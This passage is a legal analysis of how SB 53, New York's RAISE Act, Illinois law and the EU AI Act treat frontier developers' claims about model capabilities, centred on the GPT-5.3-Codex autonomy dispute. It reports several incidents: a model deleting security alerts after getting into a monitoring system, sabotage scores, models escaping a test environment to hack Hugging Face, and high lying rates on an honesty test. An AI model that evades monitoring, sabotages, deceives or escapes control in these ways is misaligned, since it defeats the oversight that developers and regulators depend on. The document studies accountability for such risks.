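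It can do this in a system card. Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and do not have to make any claim about dangerous capabilities.

The Assembly committee explains the purpose of these reports by citing the expert group that advised the governor, which pointed to the tobacco industry's concealment of what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. Case B resembles that on a small scale. But the duty covers only assessments that the developer conducted "pursuant to" its framework, so the developer could claim that the 57% run was an engineering experiment, not a framework assessment. Whether that claim would succeed depends on how the framework describes testing. The developer also only has to publish summaries, and the committee notes that the bill sets no particular standards for them.

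Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request, but a false statement in one could still break the law because the ban isn't limited to public statements.

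Developers may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Business groups told the committee it would be better not to require disclosure of confidential information in the first place.

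These rules work reasonably well when a developer redacts the details of a dangerous test, because readers can see that something is missing. They do much less in Case B, where the developer never put the 57% figure in the document, so it had nothing to redact and readers saw no sign of a gap. The five-year rule may not even require the developer to keep the log of a run it never wrote up.

### The penalty and its gap

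A large frontier developer that breaks the ban faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, but the act lists no factors for judging severity.

The ban on misstatements about catastrophic risk applies to all frontier developers, but SB 53 sets a penalty only for large ones. There are probably few smaller frontier developers, given the cost of training a frontier model. But the act measures size by revenue in the previous calendar year, so a well-funded newcomer could release its first frontier model while it still counted as small. The act leaves remedies under other laws in place, which might cover some of these cases.

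While the bill was pending, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations raised a related objection. They wanted the law to depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and they cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small firms can build models as capable, and potentially as risky, as those of large firms.

SB 53 does not define "violation" either. The penalty section refers to a developer that "makes a statement" in breach of the ban, which suggests that each statement counts as a violation. Suppose M's developer repeats "below the threshold" in its system card, a blog post and an interview. The maximum penalty is $1 million if a court treats these as one misstatement and $3 million if it treats them as three. The same question arises if a single system card makes separate false claims about hacking, biology and self-improvement.

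The same penalty applies to a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document or to comply with its own framework. The good-faith exception doesn't cover either failure. If the Attorney General can't prove that a claim was misleading, it may be easier to show instead that the developer didn't do the testing it promised in its framework. The accusation against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex also concerned what a framework required.

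### How the bill was softened

SB 53 replaced a tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Under SB 1047, a developer whose model caused serious harm could have owed 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group, and SB 53 drew on its report.

Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to the Assembly committee's 11 September 2025 analysis of the final version, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. They removed the tiered penalties and the requirement for independent audits from 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

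Legislators also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. Keeping the separate term might have made it easier to argue that the law covers claims that a model can't do something, since those are claims about capabilities.

At least one change instead broadened the definition of catastrophic risk. An earlier analysis by the same committee gave the threshold as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the enacted law lowered it to 50.

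The business groups still considered the reduced penalty excessive. They described it as a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct a violation before being fined. The enacted law has no such period. Anthropic supported the bill, partly because it would make companies publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told a hearing that it would "establish a penalty of $1 million per violation", according to CalMatters, but that figure is a maximum.

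### New York and Illinois

Two other states have since adopted the same rule about false statements. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (legal alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

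According to the National Law Review's summary, the original RAISE Act banned "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents that developers produced under the act. The amended text on the New York State Senate's website instead has California's two prohibitions and its exception.

For the Attorney General, this is mostly an improvement. Under the original test, a developer that tested carelessly but believed its results would have had a strong defence, because it didn't know its claim was wrong. Its belief must now also have been reasonable. The ban now covers interviews and blog posts too. But New York dropped the explicit mention of omissions and reduced the penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that a first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million, down from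 $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million, down from $30 million.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies SB 53's prohibitions and exception almost word for word. Like SB 53, it bans every frontier developer from misstating catastrophic risk, but its penalty applies only to large ones.

| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
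| Exception for good-faith, reasonable statements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Private lawsuits over false statements | No provision either way, but only the Attorney General can recover the penalty | The act creates no right to sue | The act creates no right to sue |
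| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |

How a court counts violations matters even more when later violations carry higher penalties. If it treated the same claim in a system card, a blog post and an interview as three violations, the maximum penalty would be $7 million in Illinois, compared with $3 million in California. The Illinois figure assumes that a second statement counts as a "subsequent violation" before a court has ruled on the first, which the Illinois act doesn't settle.

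Illinois's audits could matter more than its penalties. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the section of the act that contains the false-statement ban. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer published and other material reasonably necessary for the audit. An auditor who checked the test logs behind a system card might find the 57% run.

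### Cases A, B and C under SB 53

If M's developer is a large frontier developer, the hacking tasks test M working alone, and the 50% threshold comes from the framework the developer published under SB 53, then "below the threshold" is probably a statement about catastrophic risk, or at least about how the developer manages it.

Case B is the most likely violation. The developer told the public that M was below 50% when its records showed 57%. It would have to rely on the exception, which would depend largely on why it left the run out. The omission could be honest and reasonable if M had found the answers to the tasks online and staff wrote down at the time that this made the run invalid, but not if staff dropped the run because it would have delayed the release.

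Case B is harder if the engineers who ran the better test never told the people who wrote the system card. The writers believed what they published, but the company had the contrary result. SB 53 has no rule on whose good faith counts in a large organisation. The developer might still lose on reasonableness, because it is careless to publish safety claims without collecting its own test results.

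The 57% run could also lead to two other violations. If it was an assessment under the framework, the developer should have summarised the result when it released M. And if the framework required stronger safeguards above 50%, the developer may have violated it by releasing M without them. If the court counted the false statement and these two failures separately, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

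The outcome in Case A is uncertain. The developer reported everything it knew, so it probably acted in good faith, and the Attorney General can't show that M was above 50%. The case would depend on whether the confident headline misled the public despite the details further down, and on whether so little testing could reasonably support that headline. A developer that tested its model with features switched off that its paying customers use would have difficulty defending its claim. A developer whose testing was about as limited as everyone else's would argue that it met the industry standard, and a court might accept that.

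The developer's framework could settle Case A more simply. If the developer promised in it that testers would try to match the methods of a capable attacker, and they didn't, the developer failed to comply with its own framework, and good faith is no defence. If the framework didn't cover elicitation, the Attorney General would still have to argue about what was reasonable.

In Case C, the developer should not be liable for its original statement. Even if a court read the statement broadly and found it false from the start, the developer's thorough testing with the tools available at the time made the statement reasonable.

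Once the developer learns of the 61% result, repeating the claim without mentioning it would be hard to defend as reasonable. It is less clear whether the developer can leave the old system card on its website. SB 53 prohibits making a misleading statement but does not expressly require developers to correct one that has become outdated. A new report is due only when the developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. If that report states that the new model is no more capable than M, which was below the threshold, the developer will be relying on an assessment it has good reason to doubt.

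## The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute over long-range autonomy

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and for the first time treated one of its models as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies keep to their safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which had been in force for little more than a month. The group said the High rating required OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning against a model that deceives its developer or works against it. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability.

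OpenAI's obligation to apply the safeguards therefore depended on its claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI made this claim while admitting that it had no robust test for that ability.

### The disputed wording

A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists each capability level's definition, its risks and the safeguards it calls for. For High cybersecurity, OpenAI described two risks. One is that attackers could automate and scale up their operations. The other, whose description begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", is that a model could get around OpenAI's monitoring and sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model), which could leave the company unable to keep track of all other risks.

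OpenAI wrote in the safeguards column that it would "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment, meaning heavy use of the model inside the company. OpenAI didn't mention autonomy there.

OpenAI addressed the gap in a note near the end of its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when high cyber capability and long-range autonomy occur together.

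There is a decent argument for this reading. The column heading describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", so each one should address a risk described beside it. Misalignment safeguards clearly address only one risk in that row, the one that depends on autonomy.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained that OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous when it should have admitted to not following its plan, or changed the plan before the release. "It doesn't look ambiguous to me," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion.

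The framework's layout supports the critics. When OpenAI wanted to limit a safeguard, it put the limit in the safeguards column. In the same row, for example, safeguards against misuse apply "for external deployment". OpenAI could have added a condition about autonomy in that column too.

In an appendix, OpenAI also listed claims it could make to show that it had dealt with the danger of a misaligned model. The first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would support with evaluations of long-range autonomy. If a lack of autonomy meant that no safeguards were needed at all, OpenAI would have had little reason to list it as a way of meeting the requirement. However, OpenAI described the appendix as illustrative.

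A third passage is of limited help. In its entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI wrote that if a model is High in any tracked category, the response might be to require a "misalignment" safeguards report. Read literally, this applies whether or not the model is autonomous. But that reading would also cover the earlier models that OpenAI treated as High in biology, and the passage's place in the entry on autonomy suggests that OpenAI had autonomous models in mind.

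The critics have the better reading, though the text isn't as clear as they claim.

### Who loses if nobody can measure autonomy

On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had to either put the safeguards in place or show that it didn't need them. It would have had trouble doing either. OpenAI wrote that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. It did think the monitoring suggested the model had a low propensity for misalignment.

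OpenAI's reading would require the Attorney General to show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. He would probably fail, because nobody had a good way to measure it. The dispute over a few words in a table is therefore mostly about which side the uncertainty should count against.

Mowshowitz argues in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that a company that can't rule out a dangerous level of autonomy has to assume that the model has it. This argument works even on OpenAI's reading. OpenAI had followed the same rule for cybersecurity, where it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but applied the rating because it couldn't rule that level out. For autonomy, however, OpenAI wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" of the ability, and treated that as enough reason not to assume the model had it.

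This inconsistency is hard to defend on safety grounds, but it is weaker as proof that OpenAI broke its framework. The framework has no High level for autonomy and does not require OpenAI to assume autonomy when in doubt. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group uses all the available evidence to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

A company in this position has a strong incentive to conclude that its model lacks the ability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, said that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, and adds that he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

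### Was GPT-5.3-Codex autonomous?

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as a model's ability to carry out a long sequence of actions that amounts to a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. This includes deceiving people when the attack requires it. A coding assistant that works unattended for an afternoon doesn't necessarily meet this definition.

OpenAI named Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks at a computer's command line, as one of its proxies for long-range autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on version 2.0, compared with 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, and 65.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Mowshowitz. A score that high is odd evidence that the model lacks the ability. It might still be compatible with low autonomy, but OpenAI had no threshold that readers could use to judge this.

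Other results in the system card point towards autonomy:

- In simulated attacks on computer networks, the model solved 80% of scenarios, up from 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI itself wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- In one of those scenarios, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log, used it to get into the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. OpenAI then fixed the oversight that had made this possible.
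- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave it a mean sabotage score of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that the gains might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on inability.

The deleted alerts are the most troubling of these because the risk OpenAI described in the disputed row includes getting around monitoring.

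Some evidence also supports OpenAI's side. The security company Irregular gave the model a set of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, and it solved none of them. In Irregular's other tests, the model often asked for hints or gave up, contrary to its instructions, and the testers had to restart it. OpenAI's simulated networks had no defenders who might interrupt an attack. Apollo's tasks were short, and Apollo had explicitly told the model to commit sabotage.

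OpenAI may well have been right that GPT-5.3-Codex fell short of the company's definition of long-range autonomy, but the results it published don't establish that, and some would make a cautious reader doubt it.

### Breaking the framework and misstating compliance

Two violations of SB 53 are possible here: breaking the framework and misstating compliance with it. The good-faith exception covers only misstatements.

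The first accusation is more dangerous for OpenAI, because sincerely believing its own interpretation of its framework is no defence if a court reads the framework differently. OpenAI would have to persuade the court that its interpretation was correct, or that a company can't break a rule with two reasonable meanings.

SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. In contract disputes, courts often resolve ambiguity against the party that drafted the document, and OpenAI alone drafted its framework. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the law requires little, since a company picks its own safety plan, may change it as needed, and must then follow it and not lie about it. His group argues that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. If ambiguity were a complete defence, companies would have a reason to write vague frameworks.

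OpenAI could reply that a framework isn't a contract, and that courts are wary of imposing penalties under unclear rules. That wariness usually protects people from unclear laws written by the state, so it has less force when a company wrote the rule itself.

The Attorney General would also have to show that the Preparedness Framework was the document SB 53 bound OpenAI to follow in February, as the Midas Project assumed. He would then have to show that OpenAI was using the model internally on a large scale, because the disputed safeguards concern internal use, not the public release.

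The case that OpenAI made a misleading statement is weaker. One possible example is in the system card's introduction, where OpenAI wrote that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards". Someone who read no further might think OpenAI had put every required safeguard in place. But the passage goes on to discuss people who might misuse the model, and OpenAI did have safeguards against them. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, similarly states that the rating requires additional safeguards. It describes training the model to refuse malicious requests and sending suspicious traffic to a weaker model.

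OpenAI also told Nolan that it was confident it complied with SB 53. The good-faith exception would help it, because it disclosed its interpretation of the framework, the lack of a proper autonomy test and the limits of its monitoring when it released the model. A company trying to hide a violation would not usually do that. The Attorney General would have to argue that no reasonable company could have read the framework as OpenAI did.

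The claim about autonomy could itself be a statement about catastrophic risk, because SB 53's list includes a model evading its developer's control. But OpenAI's careful wording, "We do not yet have evidence" of the ability, is false only if the company did have evidence, and a court would have to decide whether the results on long tasks counted. A spokesperson said that the model did not demonstrate long-range autonomy on proxy tests and that internal experts agreed. Based on what OpenAI published, this is closest to Case A, where the testing is thin but the developer describes it openly.

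Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI did violate SB 53, but he sees a drawback in how the law ends up punishing the company for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. Critics would have had much less basis for accusing a company with a weaker framework and a less candid system card.

### Evidence that could settle it

OpenAI's internal records, such as drafts and emails from early 2025, might show whether the people who wrote the table meant autonomy to be a condition. It would also matter when OpenAI "recently realized" that the text was ambiguous. The defence looks sincere if staff had planned on the narrower reading for months, but it looks like an excuse if they noticed the problem only after the model had passed the cyber thresholds and the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI promised in the framework to document the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's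 reasoning, so some of these records should exist.

An investigator examining autonomy would want the full proxy results, any cut-offs staff chose before seeing those results, and the reasons the experts gave. Someone could also test whether the original model can carry out a long attack on a defended test network without human guidance. Success would be strong evidence against OpenAI, but failure would do little to settle the dispute.

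### What happened afterwards

OpenAI said in February that it would make its meaning explicit in future versions of the framework. It is unclear whether the company ever rewrote the passage. In May it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework. In an August statement that Mowshowitz quotes, it said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

In September the Midas Project made new accusations, saying that OpenAI had promised in the new document to assign each new model a risk level from one to three in four categories, including loss of control, but had not published those levels for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article that relays Fortune's reporting, says that OpenAI denied breaking the law. OpenAI said it had assessed both models under the Preparedness Framework, which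 it called the basis of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices line up with regulation. These accusations are easier to check than the one about autonomy because anyone can look for the risk levels in a system card.

In July, two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) quotes Johnston as saying that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and reports that he asked where the safeguards were now. The attack shows that the danger OpenAI described in the disputed row was real, but not that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

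In February, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the Midas Project's complaint. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announces a subpoena to OpenAI in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks, but doesn't mention GPT-5.3-Codex. The state sued OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face attack, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

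### xAI and Grok Code Fast 1

An earlier accusation involved a much clearer rule. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI published a safety policy that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch noticed the discrepancy, and The Information reported it as Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

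xAI's defence was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do. Like OpenAI, xAI was relying on a condition that its critics couldn't find in the rule.

SB 53 did not apply to the release, which came before the law. If a company did the same thing today, the Attorney General could cite the company's own documents for both the limit and the score, and would have to argue only about which models the limit covered.

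## The EU AI Act and misleading information given to the Commission

The EU AI Act's provision on misleading information covers what a developer tells the European Commission, the EU's executive body, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Unlike SB 53, the act has no general rule restricting what a developer may tell the public about catastrophic risk. It does require developers of the most powerful models to test them properly, so a developer that claims without good evidence that its model lacks a capability may face more legal exposure for inadequate testing than for the claim itself.

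### When the developer has to prove inability

The *EU AI Act* places extra duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", which for a frontier model is normally its developer. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission explains systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the time, or from others with an equivalent impact. A model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's figure.

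A provider can argue that its model does not belong in this class. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an official page with the text as amended in July 2026, sets out the procedure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risks.

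Under Article 52, a provider can argue that its model does not present systemic risks. Although this is a claim about risk, the classification depends on capabilities, so the obvious way to argue it is to show that the model lacks the dangerous ones. The Commission must reject the arguments if they aren't good enough and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" that the model does not present those risks. The Commission doesn't have to show that the model can do anything dangerous. The parties in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute disagreed about who should lose if nobody could measure autonomy. Article 52 resolves that kind of uncertainty against the developer.

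The Act doesn't define "sufficiently substantiated", but its wording gives some clues. The argument has to be about the particular model, so a general complaint that computing power is a poor measure of danger shouldn't succeed. It also has to cover systemic risks in general, and M's score of 38% on hacking tasks doesn't measure the risk from biological weapons or loss of control. Scores also depend heavily on elicitation, so a provider that can't show how hard its testers tried to draw out the model's abilities has probably not substantiated much.

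A provider whose argument fails must meet the duties it hoped to avoid, but it isn't fined for the failure. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, Article 52 lets the provider request a reassessment after at least six months, with new reasons. The article contains no such provision for a provider whose argument failed at the notification stage.

Leading developers have little reason to use this procedure, because they advertise their models as the most capable available. Their claims about what a model cannot do usually matter later, when they accept that the model carries systemic risk but argue that the risk is low enough for release.

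### Requests, evaluations and required measures

The Commission would normally start with a request for information under Article 91 (reproduced in RGPD's *Power to request documentation and information*). It may ask for the documentation that the act requires and any additional information it needs to assess compliance, which could include test logs that a developer never meant to publish. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. It must also warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

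If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the act's panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the rules for these evaluations. The Commission may ask for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and for every level of access the developer's own staff have. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging so that it can't see what the testers are doing.

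These powers address much of the problem with claims that a model cannot do something. Outside testers often have worse access than the developer, so the developer can dismiss a low score as irrelevant or a high one as the product of unusual tools. Testers with employee-level access could rerun the developer's own tests with better elicitation, although a low score would still not prove that the model lacks the ability.

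According to ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz*, the EU's cybersecurity agency tests the most important models, but it waited months for access because the United States briefly stopped exports. An EU official told the news agency AFP that this could happen again.

Under Article 93 the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission can use these powers even if nobody lied. If its testers found that M was above the cyber threshold and posed a serious systemic risk, it could require stronger safeguards without first deciding whether the statement "below the threshold" was an honest mistake.

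The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can do so only if the case is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage, and the evidence at first sight shows an infringement.

### What Article 101 punishes

The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four things for which the Commission can fine a provider that acted "intentionally or negligently":

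- infringing the relevant provisions of the act
- failing to comply with a request under Article 91, or supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information"
- failing to carry out a measure under Article 93
- failing to give access for an evaluation under Article 92.

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. ZDFheute puts the maximum for OpenAI at just under €400 million, based on its 2025 figures.

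Because negligence is enough for a fine, the Commission doesn't need to prove that a developer knew its answer was false. It could fine a developer that believed its answer but didn't check it. Article 101 has no equivalent of SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but a developer that took reasonable care wouldn't be negligent, so it gets much of the same protection.

The three adjectives cover different faults. An answer is incorrect if it gives M's score as 38% when the log shows 57%. It is misleading if every number is right but the reader still gets the wrong idea. It is incomplete if the developer left out something the Commission had asked for, even if nobody was misled. Legislators didn't add the word "materially", but the Commission has to consider the gravity of the infringement when it sets the fine, and a heavy fine for a trivial gap would be disproportionate.

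The Commission titled its first requests "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Mondaq, a company that receives a "simple" request from the AI Office about an AI system (a product built on a model) doesn't have to reply, and can't be fined for an answer that is merely incomplete. A model developer might claim the same treatment, but that argument looks weak because Article 101 doesn't distinguish simple requests about models from other requests.

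### Whether a system card counts

The phrase "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" doesn't specify who has to receive the information. It comes straight after the words about Article 91 requests, so on the narrowest reading it covers only answers to those requests. The Commission's summary of the article supports this reading by referring to "requested information", but the summary isn't legally binding. A wider reading would include anything a provider sends to the Commission, such as arguments under Article 52.

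The widest reading, in which a developer "supplies" information to the Commission by publishing it, is hard to accept. All the other specific items on the list concern a provider's dealings with the Commission, and courts are reluctant to apply a penalty to conduct that its wording doesn't clearly cover.

| Where the developer states that M is "below the threshold" | Can the Commission fine it for misleading information? |
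|---|---|
| Press release or interview | Almost certainly not |
| System card | Not for publishing it, but yes if the developer submits it in answer to a request |
| Argument under Article 52 | Only on the wider reading |
| Reply to an Article 91 request | Yes |

If the Commission doubts a claim in a system card, it can avoid most of this problem by sending the developer an Article 91 request for the evidence behind the claim. The developer must then either repeat the claim in a document to which Article 101 clearly applies, or qualify it.

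A public claim can also lead to a fine indirectly. The first item on the list covers breaches of the act's other duties, and Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. A system card that describes weak tests is evidence of a breach even if the card is accurate. The EU's separate law on unfair commercial practices applies to purely commercial claims.

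cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act, thinks warnings about AI wiping out humanity could be part of companies' marketing. She added that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. Her remark gives developers another reason to prefer claims that their models lack dangerous capabilities.

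### How much testing is enough

The most detailed official guidance so far is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they comply with the act. Those that don't sign must show compliance another way. The code's Safety and Security chapter calls for signatories to send the AI Office a Model Report for each model with systemic risk that they put on the market.

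In this report, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable. It describes its evaluations and their results, and includes randomly chosen inputs and outputs so that officials can interpret the scores themselves. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This is much like the falsification statement that Reed, McCaslin and Righetti found missing from earlier reports.

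Under the chapter, testers should use state-of-the-art elicitation methods to reduce the risk of missing a capability, and should guard against sandbagging. They have to match the elicitation that relevant attackers could manage, and the tools and scaffolding that the developer expects people to use with the model, so they cannot test it with weaker settings than customers get.

Signatories must also leave a safety margin when they decide that a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for uncertainty, including the possibility that testers failed to elicit the model's full capabilities or that those capabilities improve after the assessment. The chapter doesn't specify how large the margin must be. M's 38% is 12 points below its threshold. That margin might be generous if better tools usually add three points, but not if they usually add twenty. A developer can't explain why its margin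 is wide enough if it never looked into how much better tools usually add.

Breaking a promise in the code isn't one of the four grounds for a fine in Article 101. But the Commission can use the code's description of competent testing when deciding whether a developer was negligent. It must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Presumably this is meant to reward companies that sign, though a company that signed and then ignored its commitments probably wouldn't get much of a reduction.

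The chapter's main weakness is that the Commission depends on developers' own accounts of their tests. In November 2026, several civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, raised this in an open letter to EU leaders. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argued that the most demanding obligations rest on "self-declarations" and that the EU should build the capacity to verify evaluation results.

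### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. It cannot fine providers over models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

The Commission had adopted the procedural rules on 20 July. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The reply must be correct, complete and not misleading. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, normally up to ten years in total. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed because of incomplete or misleading information. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

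The Commission sent its first requests in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen later said about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. The Commission included guidance on how outside evaluation should work with its questions. Any company that ignores this guidance will find it harder to argue later that it took reasonable care.

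In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Euronews report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. "Investigating" is slightly misleading, because a request for information comes before any formal proceedings for a fine.

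Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers models that are still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This dispute matters less for a claim about a released model like M, but it could matter a good deal if a developer claimed that a model it used only internally lacked some dangerous capability.

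On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Not knowing could become a defence to a charge of supplying incomplete information, but only for a company that had made a reasonable effort to find out.

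By early December there was still no public sign of formal proceedings or a fine against a model provider, though Virkkunen had described investigations as a possible next step. No published account suggests that the Commission has challenged a particular claim that a model cannot do something, although its questions about outside evaluation could lead it to one. ZDFheute reports that a full procedure usually takes months or years and, citing an EU official, that the EU's dependence on the United States affects enforcement.

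### Cases A, B and C under the AI Act

Suppose that M's training passed the computing threshold, that M is on sale in the EU and that its developer has signed the code.

In Case B, the developer probably hasn't broken the rule on misleading information just by publishing a system card that omits the 57% run. That changes if the Commission asks for the results of all cyber evaluations of M and the developer sends only the 38% result. That answer is incomplete, and the Commission doesn't have to prove that the 57% run was sound or that any official was misled. Even if the run was invalid, which could excuse the omission under SB 53, the developer should have sent the result and explained the problem.

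It also matters less whether the people who wrote the answer knew about the run, because replying to a regulator without asking the company's own engineers for their results is a good example of negligence.

But whether an answer is complete depends on the question. If the Commission asks only for the evidence cited in the system card, the 38% figure may be a complete answer, though it could still mislead. Officials who want to detect Case B therefore need to ask for every run on the relevant tests, including those that staff abandoned or considered faulty.

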